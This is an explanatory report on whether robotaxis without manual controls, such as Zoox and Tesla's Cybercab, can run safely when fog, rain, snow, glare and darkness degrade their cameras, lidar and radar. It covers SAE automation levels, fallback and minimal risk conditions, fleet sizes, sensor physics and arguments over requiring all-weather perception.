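# Whether driverless fleets can run without steering wheels or pedals when weather and light impair their sensors

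## What driverless operation without manual controls means

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Most robotaxis on American roads still have a steering wheel and pedals in front of an empty driver's seat. A smaller but fast-growing number have no manual controls, meaning no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. These include the two-seat Tesla Cybercab and a vehicle run by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, in which passengers sit facing each other.

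Suppose a driverless car without manual controls is doing 40 miles an hour before sunrise when the road dips into a fog bank. The driver of an ordinary car would slow down and might turn off the road to wait. The passengers in this car cannot do either, even if they hold driving licences, because they have nothing to steer or brake with. Any response has to come from the automated driving system (the hardware and software that do all of the driving within set limits, with no human supervising from the seat) or from remote company staff.

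Something similar has already happened with smoke instead of fog. In July 2026, Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke, after a software fault led one of them into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

Much of the dispute about driverless fleets without manual controls concerns perception, which means detecting, classifying and tracking the road and everything on it from sensor data. Some people want perception to work reliably in every condition before manual controls are removed. Others think a fleet only needs to stay within stated limits and stop when the weather exceeds them. A third group expects cameras and good software to handle poor weather and light. These groups often use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined before the arguments can be compared.

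### The levels, and who the fallback is

The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts systems into six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. For a car in fog, the useful difference between the levels is who has to perform the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or conditions go beyond what it can handle.

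At Level 2 the system steers and brakes while a human watches the road and serves as the fallback. Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which private owners use, works this way. People commonly call this driver assistance, although SAE uses that name for Level 1 and calls Level 2 partial automation. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its limits and also serves as the fallback. A Level 5 system does the same wherever and whenever a competent person could drive. Every fleet discussed below works within limits, so none is at Level 5.

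A Level 3 system drives the car, but a person must stay ready to take over. Under an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the system prompts that person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 90 metres through fog during a five-second handover, which may or may not give someone who was reading enough time to take over. In a robotaxi with nobody ready to drive, no one can respond to the prompt, so the 2016 edition requires a Level 4 system to be capable of performing the fallback itself.

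A Level 4 car can still have a steering wheel, and its maker can allow a passenger to use it, but the passenger has no duty to. The law firm Simmons Wavelength's table of who does what at each level, *Level of Driving Automation*, lists performing the fallback as optional for a Level 4 passenger.

An automation level describes how a system and a person are supposed to divide the work, not how well the system performs. A system designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 even if it turns out to handle fog badly.

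### Limits, stopping, and help from a distance

A driverless system's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds, hours, weather and light in which the company designed it to work. Passengers mostly notice these limits when they can't get a ride. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told people who opened its app that "we're paused for now due to weather" (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco*, 2026).

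A geofence is the geographic part of a vehicle's operational design domain, a boundary that the vehicle may not cross. Tesla's Austin geofence covered 690 square miles after an enlargement on 2 December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). The domain also covers weather, so a car can be well inside its geofence, on a familiar street, and still be outside its domain because fog has formed.

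A Level 4 system needs a fallback for when something goes wrong. When an engine overheats on a motorway, a human driver sees the gauge climb, signals, and moves across to the shoulder. The system has to do the equivalent, including detecting the problem.

A successful fallback ends in what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry working paper from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, uses the standard's definition: a condition to which a person or the system may bring the vehicle, after the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In practice this means a stable stop, such as at the kerb with hazard lights flashing.

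As worded here, the definition of a minimal risk condition requires a reduction in risk but doesn't specify where the car should stop. During the San Francisco floods, one Waymo idled in the middle of a road while its rider had instructions to stay inside. It is unclear whether that car had reached a minimal risk condition or had merely stopped. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. The ambiguity matters in practice when fog keeps a car from sensing the road and it stops, because the fog also hides the car from the traffic behind it.

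Remote staff can help in two ways that people often confuse, and the 2021 revision of J3016 defines them separately, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. In one, remote assistance, a person supplies information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymos froze at junctions that their software should have treated as all-way stops. A stuck car normally contacts remote staff for this kind of help, but that day there were too many requests for the available staff to handle, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

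In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a data link. For example, an employee at a desk with a wheel, pedals and screens might move a stranded car round the corner to a parking space. A car without a steering wheel could therefore still have a human fallback in principle, and the 2016 text of J3016 explicitly allows for a remote driver. But the remote driver sees the road through the car's own sensors, so fog that obscures the cameras' view also obscures the driver's.

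### An empty seat, a missing wheel, a blind sensor

Cars like the Cybercab raise three questions: whether anyone on board is ready to drive, whether the car has manual controls, and whether the system can see. The answers vary independently, but arguments about these cars tend to conflate them. "Ready" here means awake, attentive and within reach of working controls, so an adult with a licence is not necessarily ready. The table shows the combinations of readiness and controls, and leaves sight aside for now.

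| | Manual controls | No manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| A ready driver on board | Tesla's ride-hailing cars in California; private cars using driver assistance. The fallback is a person. | None of the passenger services discussed here. A ready person would have nothing to drive with. |
| No ready driver on board | Waymo; Tesla's Model Y robotaxis in Texas and Florida. The fallback is the system. | Zoox; Tesla's Cybercab. The fallback is the system. |

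A Waymo has a steering wheel and a Zoox does not, but if either drives into fog at 40 miles an hour, nobody on board will take over. The human fallback is lost once a car runs without a driver. Taking out the steering wheel as well mainly removes a way for a person to move the car after it has stopped, and that loss needs to be weighed separately.

The objection that nobody can take over if a Cybercab can't see applies equally to several thousand Waymos. The missing steering wheel is therefore not enough by itself to justify accepting Waymo's service and rejecting Tesla's. A different reason is needed, which could be a difference in sensors, driving record, or what happens after the car stops.

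The larger difference in the table is between the rows, and it affects how far evidence from one row applies to another. Tesla offers rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but every car has a human safety driver, so the state treats the service like a chauffeured car company (Teslarati, *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California*, 2026). A smooth ride there is therefore evidence for the top row. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* explains that software can drive smoothly and confidently when someone is waiting to correct it, so its performance with a safety driver will not necessarily predict its performance without one.

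Poor visibility can impair the sensors with or without a driver, and with or without manual controls, because neither a driver nor a steering wheel helps a camera see further. Tesla has faced a federal investigation into its self-driving software's problems in reduced visibility, while the Zoox smoke recall involved cars with no manual controls. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) claims that the company's system handles rain, fog and sandstorms. This is the company's own account, but if it is accurate, removing the steering wheel would not change the system's ability to handle those conditions.

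A driver's presence does change the consequences of a perception failure. A person in the driver's seat can see the road without relying on the car's sensors. People also see poorly in fog, but they can at least recognize it and slow the car when the software does not. Without a driver, the system has to detect its own impairment. If it fails to, nothing triggers the fallback, however well the stopping routine is designed.

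### The fleets

The rest of this report refers to four groups of vehicles. Waymo, the largest operator, adds its technology to existing vehicles and keeps their conventional controls. Zoox built a new vehicle without them. Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reports that Zoox serves the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas, and that in November 2026 it began carrying employees, their friends and their families in Santa Monica. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis are versions of a car on general sale, have a steering wheel and pedals, and run with no one in the driver's seat in five Texas and three Florida cities. Tesla's Cybercab has neither wheel nor pedals. It began public rides in Austin in early September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*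 (2026). Zoox holds a federal exemption from some safety standards, whereas Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, and the federal regulator is investigating that decision.

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. By late November, a recall of all its driverless vehicles covered 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Zoox's fleet is much smaller, with about 100 vehicles in August 2026, according to Mint's *Amazon’s toaster-shaped robotaxis are hitting the road*. Reuters' *US grants Amazon's Zoox first approval for steering-wheel-free robotaxis* reported that the exemption allows Zoox up to 2,500 more in each of two years.

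The best public source for Tesla's numbers is the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' register of automated vehicles. Tesla had 734 Model Ys and 1,107 Cybercabs on it on 27 November, including 285 Cybercabs added in a single day, according to Tesla Mag's *285 Cybercab en un jour*. The register leaves out the Florida cars and includes every vehicle that Tesla is allowed to run driverless in Texas, even if it isn't in use. Tesla Mag's *200 Cybercab d'un coup* (2026) points out that the register doesn't list the city, the number of trips, or whether a safety monitor, an employee who watches the system and can intervene, is on board.

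The gap between registered and working cars has varied. On 10 October, when the register listed 319 Cybercabs, Tesla said that it had more than 300 in service in Austin. Tesla Mag's *300 Cybercab à Austin* (2026) observed that the two figures nearly matched. Tesla also said that the number in service was eight times that of a month before, which implies that slightly fewer than 40 were running in the second week of September. Yet on 4 September ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reported that Tesla was deploying about 1,000 in Austin. That number makes more sense as the size of the planned deployment than as a count of cars on the street.

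The only figure of this sort for late November is shaky. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, on a small technology site, reports that riders had logged 518 different Cybercabs. Riders miss some cars, and some of those they logged may since have left service, so the working fleet could be larger or smaller than 518. The count does suggest that far more Cybercabs were registered than were in service by then. Even a few hundred working Cybercabs would be several times Zoox's whole fleet, and the public has been riding in them for three months, in two Texas cities, during a single autumn.

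## How fog, rain, glare and darkness reduce what sensors detect

Waymo and Zoox robotaxis detect the road with cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's use only cameras. A camera collects light that the scene gives off or reflects. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and radar does much the same with radio waves about 4 mm long. Fog droplets, raindrops and snowflakes interact differently with each kind of wave, so a condition that nearly disables one sensor may barely affect another.

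### Cameras

A camera's lens focuses light onto a grid of pixels, each of which measures brightness by collecting photons for a few milliseconds. Software detects a pedestrian from differences in brightness and colour between neighbouring pixels. It estimates the pedestrian's distance indirectly, for example from their size in the image or how the image shifts as the car moves. Anything that reduces the differences between pixels makes it harder to detect the pedestrian and estimate their distance.

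Fog reduces a pedestrian's contrast with the background in two ways. Its droplets scatter some of the light reflected by the pedestrian away from the camera lens, and they scatter daylight towards it, which adds a grey haze to the image. A black coat looks paler the farther away it is, until it matches the fog behind it.

Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light still travelling, so the loss is exponential. If an object has contrast C₀ with its background from close up, its contrast at distance R is

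C = C₀ × e^(−σR)

where σ, the extinction coefficient, measures how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light. Weather services usually report visibility instead. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes sensors that measure the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Calling that distance V and solving e^(−σV) = 0.05 gives σ ≈ 3/V. A report from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1979) reached the same figure by way of human eyesight, since reported daytime visibility corresponds well to a contrast of 5%.

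In fog with a visibility of 100 m, σ is therefore 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian 60 m away keeps e^(−1.8), or about 17%, of their contrast, so a coat with 50% contrast in clear air has about 8% left. If visibility drops to 50 m, less than 3% of the contrast survives, and the coat has between 1% and 2% left.

By day, software has a fair chance of finding an object at 8% contrast. At night its chances are worse, because fewer photons reach the sensor and they arrive at random. A pixel that collects an average of 10,000 photons varies by about 100 (the square root), or 1%, from one exposure to the next. A pixel that collects an average of only 100 varies by about 10, or 10%, enough to hide an 8% difference. Averaging over neighbouring pixels reduces this noise but loses detail. A longer exposure gathers more photons, but a car doing 45 mph moves more than half a metre in a thirtieth of a second,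 which blurs nearby objects. Headlights help on a clear night, but in fog they also light up the droplets just ahead of the car, which reduces contrast further.

Low sun can overload a camera with light. Each pixel can hold only so much charge, and once it is full, more light doesn't change its reading. A full pixel reads white whether it covers the sun's glare on the road or a person standing in that glare, and later processing cannot recover the difference. Cameras reduce the problem by combining short and long exposures, but dirt and droplets on the lens cover still spread glare into parts of the picture well away from the sun.

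Droplets on a camera's housing can blur its image as much as heavy rain in the air. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, describe an outdoor site run by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office. From January 2022 to March 2024, cameras, lidars and radars there observed fixed targets up to 250 m away while other instruments measured the weather. On one of the few days the paper analyses in detail, the camera's image became less sharp as a morning downpour grew heavier. Later that day, less than 7 mm of rain an hour was falling, but droplets on the window of the camera's housing at times reduced sharpness more than the downpour had. The comparison is imperfect because the heaviest rain fell before sunrise, when the target was hard to make out anyway.

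Those cameras stood still in a field, away from road spray and mud. A lens on a moving car can be obscured much more. *DinoRADE* (2026) estimated how often weather had obstructed the camera used for K-Radar, a driving dataset with a good deal of rain, fog and snow. Out of 35,000 images, about 7,500 were partly obscured, 4,800 heavily and 4,900 completely. Heated lenses, water-repellent coatings and wipers help, so a well-equipped robotaxi should lose fewer images.

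### Lidar

A lidar pulse takes 0.4 microseconds to reach a car 60 m away and come back. The sensor converts the delay into a distance, and by repeating this in many directions it builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness. It works slightly less well in daylight, because sunlight at the laser's wavelength adds background noise, and a low sun directly behind a target can overwhelm the returning pulse.

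A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of its light that survives is e^(−2σR). For a target 60 m away in 100 m visibility, this is e^(−3.6), or about 3%. This assumes that fog weakens the laser's infrared light about as much as visible light, which is roughly true in dense fog. The lidar's 3% and the camera's 17% are not directly comparable, because a lidar receiver can register a very faint echo if little other light reaches it, whereas a camera can detect an object only if it differs from its background.

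In fog, droplets close to the lidar reflect part of each pulse back to it, and this backscatter can be stronger than the echo from a car beyond them. Lidars typically keep only the two or three strongest echoes from each pulse, so they can discard a car's weak echo before the detection software receives any data.

In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often lidar picks up an object's true echo in fog. They recorded 7,527 lidar frames in a car park, with machine-made fog between the sensor and cars parked 10 to 20 m away, and kept the whole returning signal instead of a few echoes. For rays that should have hit an object, the true echo was among the three strongest 87.1% of the time in the thinnest fog, which left at least 70% of the cars' clear-air signal, and 34.9% of the time in the thickest, which left under 40%. In the thickest fog, a lidar that kept only the strongest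 echo would have caught the true one 11.6% of the time.

Fog in the thickest category need not be extreme. By the formula, about 40% of a pulse remains after it travels through uniform fog with 100 m visibility to a car 15 m away and back. This matches the thickest category only roughly, because the fog machine produced patches and natural fog spreads more evenly. Still, the comparison suggests that backscatter can make a lidar lose most of its points on a nearby car while a person can still see the car clearly.

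Reported lidar ranges in fog vary widely. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review from June 2026, cites tests in which lidar returned no points beyond 20 m once visibility had dropped to 50 m, although 9% of the light should survive that round trip. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) calculated a usable range of 17 to 19 m from test-track recordings in far thicker fog, where only about 0.04% of the light would survive. Visibility on the track was about 14 m using the 5% threshold stated in the paper, but Lee's conversion uses a constant that fits a 2% threshold. Either the lidars differed greatly or the calculated range is too long, and in both cases one lidar's detection range is a poor guide to another's.

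Rain does less harm than fog for the same amount of water, because the water is in fewer, larger drops. The same review reports that rain of 45 mm an hour shortened the distance at which lidar recognized objects by about 30% and removed 45% of the valid points. At the British site, heavy rain weakened the echo from a target but slightly increased the number of points on it, perhaps because a wet surface scatters light in more directions. The number of points alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well the lidar was working.

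Falling snow, smoke, dust and spray add points to lidar data that don't come from solid objects. In one set of snowy drives from Michigan, snowflakes accounted for between 0.7% and 28% of all points. Lidar can measure the front edge of a dust cloud as if it were a surface, according to work cited in *Weather Influence and Classification with Automotive Lidar Sensors* (2019). Smoke and the spray behind a lorry can have a similar effect. If software treats such a surface as solid, it will brake hard unnecessarily, but discarding those points may also remove the few echoes from a vehicle inside the cloud.

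### Radar

Automotive radar usually sends out a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. The echo's frequency also shifts if the target is moving towards or away from the car, so radar measures speed directly, which an ordinary camera cannot do.

Radar has an advantage in fog because its waves are long. Fog droplets are typically a few hundredths of a millimetre across or smaller, about a hundredth of radar's wavelength, so the waves pass them with little loss. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, adds three densities of fog to its camera and lidar data but none to its radar data, on the grounds that simulated radar fog would introduce an error that real radars don't have. Darkness and glare don't affect radar.

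Raindrops are a few millimetres across, close to the radar's wavelength, and they affect its signal. When rain at the British site exceeded 100 mm an hour, with some hail, the radar echo from a target 175 m away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength. Smith and colleagues describe the target as almost obscured. If the whole loss came from rain along the path, the echo from a target 60 m away would fall by only about 7 decibels, to a fifth of its normal strength. Rain that heavy is rare in Britain and seldom lasts long. Raindrops close to the car also return their own echoes, known as clutter, which software has to separate from those of real objects.

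The radar signal at the site also declined gradually over one foggy morning, even though visibility stayed about the same. The researchers attributed the decline to water collecting on the targets and on the sensor.

Radar's main weakness, in all weather, is coarse resolution. The width of a radar beam is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With 4 mm waves and a 10 cm antenna, the beam spreads to about 2.4 m across at a distance of 60 m, wide enough to cover a pedestrian and the parked car beside them. The lidar that Ikeda and colleagues used has steps of a tenth of a degree, or about 10 cm at the same distance. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional processing leaves a radar with very few points per object, which affects pedestrians and cyclists most. Their software uses fuller radar data and outperformed several lidar detectors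 in bad weather. Radar also picks up strong echoes from metal that a car can safely pass, such as drain covers and overhead signs, so a strong echo straight ahead isn't always a reason to brake.

### How far ahead the car must detect

How much a loss of range matters depends on the car's speed. A car needs to detect a stationary obstacle from farther away than the distance it takes to stop. That distance is

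d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 45 mph (20 m/s), with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car covers 10 m before it starts to slow and another 50 m while braking. It needs 60 m.

Suppose that fog cuts the detection range to 30 m for a car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), which takes 0.5 s to react and brakes at 4 m/s². The car travels 10 m before it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at about 35 mph. To stop within 30 m, its speed v in m/s must satisfy 0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 30, which gives a maximum of 13.6 m/s, or about 30 mph.

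A car whose detection range is halved can still stop in time by slowing down by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With a range of 18 m, about what Lee calculated for very thick fog, a car could still travel at roughly 23 mph.

However, this calculation is optimistic. If the obstacle is an oncoming car in the wrong lane, each car has to stop within half the gap, so a 30 m range allows only about 20 mph. Snow shortens the detection range and also lengthens the braking distance. With braking at only 2 m/s², a 30 m range allows about 22 mph. Slowing to 20 or 30 mph where other people are driving at 45 also risks a rear-end collision, particularly when those drivers can't see far either. The car also has to detect that its range has shrunk before it can slow down in response.

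Detection range also depends on the object. In the same fog, a sensor might detect a lorry with reflectors at 80 m but a pedestrian in dark clothing only at 25 m. A speed chosen for the lorry would be too fast for the pedestrian, so the formula has to use the range for the hardest object to detect that the car might reasonably meet.

### Detection accuracy in real rain and snow

Researchers can calculate the loss of signal from physics, but detection software may work with a weak signal or fail with a fairly strong one. They therefore run the software on recordings from real drives and compare its output with the objects that people have marked. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, rising as the software finds more of the objects and falling as it raises more false alarms.

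Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used the K-Radar recordings, with 17,458 samples for training and 17,536 for testing. Each sample combines camera, lidar and radar data. They sorted the 58 drives by how much the weather had obscured the camera. A detector that used only lidar and radar scored 77.0 for cars when the camera's view was clear and 59.0 when it was completely blocked. A second detector's score, with the same inputs, fell from 68.8 to 38.8.

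Neither detector used the camera, so the blocked lens cannot have caused the drop. The most likely explanation is that rain and snow bad enough to cover the lens also weakened the lidar and radar signals. But the blocked group had only nine drives, and they may have differed in other ways, such as the number of cars or their distance.

The scores by type of weather show how much such differences can matter. The better of the two detectors scored 76.8 in normal weather, 53.8 in heavy snow and 89.7 in fog. The fog score was presumably higher because the foggy drives had easier traffic, or fog too thin to affect the sensors much.

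Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found an equally odd pattern in snow and partly explained it. They ran five lidar detectors on two sets of winter recordings, with 4,100 labelled frames from Michigan and 7,000 from Canada. Accuracy rose as the snowfall got heavier. But filtering the flakes out of the Michigan data improved accuracy by an average of 6.72%, so falling snow was reducing it. Filtering made almost no difference to the Canadian data, which had less snow to remove.

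Cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more lidar points, which outweighed the harm. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes a car slightly larger and covers its shiny paint with a surface that scatters light back to the sensor. They haven't tested that explanation directly, and their Michigan data has labels only for cars. Pedestrians don't collect a thick coat of snow, so it would be risky to expect the same benefit for them.

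These results make it hard to give a single figure for how much bad weather reduces detection. Yang and Bos mention an earlier estimate that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50%, but it pooled recordings from different lidars, so some of the drop may have come from the equipment. Academic detectors also train on far less data than a robotaxi company has, so their scores are better evidence of which conditions cause trouble than of how often a Waymo or a Tesla would miss something.

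### What combining sensors recovers

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture of the road. In its simplest form, it uses one sensor to fill gaps in another's data. Radar can detect a car that fog has hidden from the camera, and the camera can distinguish a pedestrian from a post when radar gives only a blur. Adding lidar to one camera-and-radar detector raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4 over all weather in K-Radar, but only from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow.

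Adding a sensor can also make detection worse. When Park and colleagues added a camera in the ordinary way to the better of their two lidar-and-radar detectors, its score with a clear view rose from 77.0 to 81.5. When the lens was completely blocked, adding the camera lowered that detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4. The software had learned to use the image and kept using it when it showed only slush or water.

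To handle blocked camera lenses, researchers trained the software to estimate how far to trust each part of the image. The better detector then scored 80.4 with a clear view, 82.1 with a partly blocked one and 59.0 with a blocked one. The gain with a partly blocked lens is the most useful result, since partial blockage is more common than full blockage. With the lens completely blocked, the method only restored the detector to the performance it would have had without a camera.

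Adding radar has had similarly mixed results. *CLOCs-R* (2026) reviews tests on another dataset, aiMotive, in which adding radar to lidar helped substantially at night but reduced accuracy in heavy rain. The dataset's creators attributed the reduction to their simple method of combining the two. The number of sensors on a car therefore only partly determines how well it copes with weather, because a lot depends on whether the software gives less weight to a sensor that is performing badly.

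Fusion works best when the sensors fail for different reasons. The table sets out the main effects of each condition.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses signal twice over; false echoes near the car | Little loss, apart from water on surfaces |
| Heavy rain | Droplets blur the image | Shorter range, fewer points | Weaker echoes, clutter close to the car |
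| Falling snow | Flakes hide objects; the lens can clog | False points from flakes | Little loss until wet snow covers the sensor |
| Smoke, dust, spray | Loses contrast | A false surface at the edge of the cloud | Little loss in smoke and dust, more in spray |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels, stray glare | Noise in the sun's direction | No effect |
| Darkness | Photon noise | No harm | No effect |
| Dirt or ice on the cover | Blurred or blocked view | Weak or missing echoes | Little loss from thin dirt, more from water or slush |

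Low sun and darkness are the clearest cases for sensor fusion, because they mainly affect the camera and lidar can still measure shapes and distances in detail. But lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so the car still depends on the camera to tell red from green, even when the sun is directly behind the signal.

Fog is a harder case because it weakens the camera and lidar together. In dense fog at night, the camera receives little light and the headlights illuminate the fog in front of it, while the lidar's weak signal is mixed with false echoes. Radar may then be the only sensor that works beyond 20 or 30 m. It can detect a stopped lorry in good time but is much less dependable for a pedestrian, so the car would have to slow to suit what its camera and lidar can still detect.

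Heavy rain and wet snow can impair cameras, lidar and radar at the same time, partly because of the water or snow in the air and partly because it covers the sensors. After the downpour at the British site, all three took time to return to normal, probably because their windows and the targets were still wet. A car's detection range could therefore still be shorter than usual after the rain had stopped, even if the forecast showed no rain.

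## The case for requiring reliable perception in all conditions first

Because weather can shorten a car's detection range so much, some critics argue that perception has to work in every condition before companies remove the driver. At its strongest, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Conditions can change in the middle of a trip.
2. The system may not know that the new conditions have impaired its perception.
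3. Nobody on board can take over.
4. Stopping can itself be dangerous.
5. So a car without a driver must perceive reliably in everything it may meet.

This is a composite. Its parts come from several writers, and most of them stop short of the conclusion in its widest sense.

A car that can't see as far as it would on a clear day can still count as perceiving reliably if it slows down to suit the shorter detection range. People slow down in a sudden downpour, and *safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, argues that automated vehicles need to adapt too.

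The argument also holds if only one of premises 2 and 4 is true. A car that doesn't detect the fog never begins its fallback, and a car that detects it immediately is still in danger if it can only stop in a lane of fast traffic. To reject the argument, a company has to show that its cars detect when their sensors are impaired and can then stop safely.

### Who holds it, and in which form

"Everything it may meet" can mean two things. The strong version covers every condition anywhere, so a robotaxi in Austin would have to cope with a Minnesota blizzard. The weak version covers every condition that can arise where and when the car operates, including weather the company has excluded but cannot prevent. It also covers whatever the car has to do to reach a safe stop.

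*Tesla’s “No Steering Wheel” dream hits a roadblock in Texas*, an article on the small car-news site ArenaEV, states the strong version of this case. It argues that removing the wheel requires perfect software that can handle "every possible situation" without human help.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has written about the problem in much more detail and holds the weak version. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Such arguments often rely on a person to keep the system within that environment, as when a pilot decides not to fly in a storm. A car without a driver has to enforce those limits itself. They therefore want to remove the reference to a given environment from the definition, so that a company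 must also explain what happens when the car leaves its intended environment.

They write that acceptable safety "must be assured regardless of the real-world environment", but the same sentence allows a car that has exceeded its limits to respond by reducing the risk, so they aren't asking it to keep driving in all conditions. Koopman's *Operational Design Domain Metrics* (2020) uses the example of a car designed for dry weather and light rain in Las Vegas, where it occasionally snows. He thinks an incomplete operational design domain might be acceptable if the system can always tell when something has forced it outside that domain.

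Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo should collect "four seasons of data in the Northeast" before it carries paying passengers there.

Unions have also asked for something close to the weak version, though not for cars that can see in all weather. The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of American transport unions, urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to reject Zoox's application for an exemption, complaining that Zoox had given too little detail about the conditions in which its cars could operate safely. If NHTSA approved the application anyway, the unions wanted it to review every change to those conditions in advance and to collect data on malfunctions, degradations and remote interventions.

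The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, is a prominent critic of Zoox, but its objections don't support either version of this case because they don't concern how well the cars see in fog. Hawkins (2024), in *Is Amazon’s robotaxi company trying to sidestep federal safety laws?*, quotes the center's director, Michael Brooks, as saying that deploying the cars would violate federal safety law. In its *comment on GM Petition for Temporary Exemption from FMVSS* (2019), the center objected to a rule change that limited public participation in exemption decisions.

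### Testing the premises

The 20 June 2026 incident behind Zoox's smoke recall bears on all four premises. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty car encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed, and emergency crews put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries and found no similar event in its records.

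Premise 1 is true, but some changes are easier to predict than others. A company can calculate when it will be dark and where the sun will be on every street at every minute, and plan around both. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* advises developers to write lighting conditions into the domain if low sun impairs their cameras. Smoke from a burning building comes without warning, and a passing lorry can cover a lens with spray in a second. Koopman and Widen's example is a torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast.

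On premise 2, Koopman and Widen argue that recognizing a departure from the domain is harder than carrying out the stop. Software that learns from examples can miss things that were rare in its training data. If few people in the training images wore yellow, for example, the software might not recognize a construction worker in yellow as a person. The Zoox recall describes a similar weakness, since the software might not detect heavy smoke. The frequency of such misses is also hard to measure. Koopman proposes tracking the share of departures that a vehicle detects, but a missed departure triggers no alert, so a company may learn of it only by investigating an incident.

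Premise 3 is true of people on board, but remote staff complicate it. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, from Koopman's newsletter, describes people as continually involved in running robotaxis. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance an "unlikely hero" but thinks the industry needs to take its effectiveness more seriously. In the Zoox incident, the recall report mentions remote guidance only after the car had stopped. The guidance helped the car leave the scene, but there is no sign that it helped while the car was driving into the smoke.

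Premise 4 is also true as worded, since stopping *can* be dangerous. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work, some after a car had immobilized itself to avoid a crash. They add that nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person. But the argument works only if stopping is also a poor alternative to driving on. On a quiet residential street in fog, a stationary car is probably safer than one that keeps moving with impaired sensors. On a fast road, both may be dangerous. Premise 4 therefore supports the argument much less for a fleet that keeps to slow streets.

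Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the strong version. They show that a car can encounter conditions nobody chose, but only conditions that occur where and when it drives. For example, a car on a 20-minute trip across Austin in July will not encounter a blizzard.

### Human drivers also fail in fog

Governments let people drive in fog even though they see badly in it. Waymo (2019) says that people rely mainly on their eyes, which fog, dust, smoke, snow and heavy rain all impair, while its cars also have radar and lidar. This is a good objection to the strong version of the requirement, reliable perception in all conditions, because no human driver could meet it. A regulator that insisted on it might keep a car that is safer than a human driver off the road in good weather because of how it would perform in a blizzard.

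But the comparison doesn't show that a robotaxi in fog is as safe as a person in fog. Showing that would require crash rates per mile in fog for both. Police reports can supply the number of human crashes, but the miles people drive in fog are much harder to count. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, also from Koopman's newsletter, explains that a fair comparison has to control for weather, roads, traffic, drivers and vehicle features. It would be unfair to compare a new robotaxi in mild weather with an average that includes drunk drivers, 20-year-old cars and dangerous storms.

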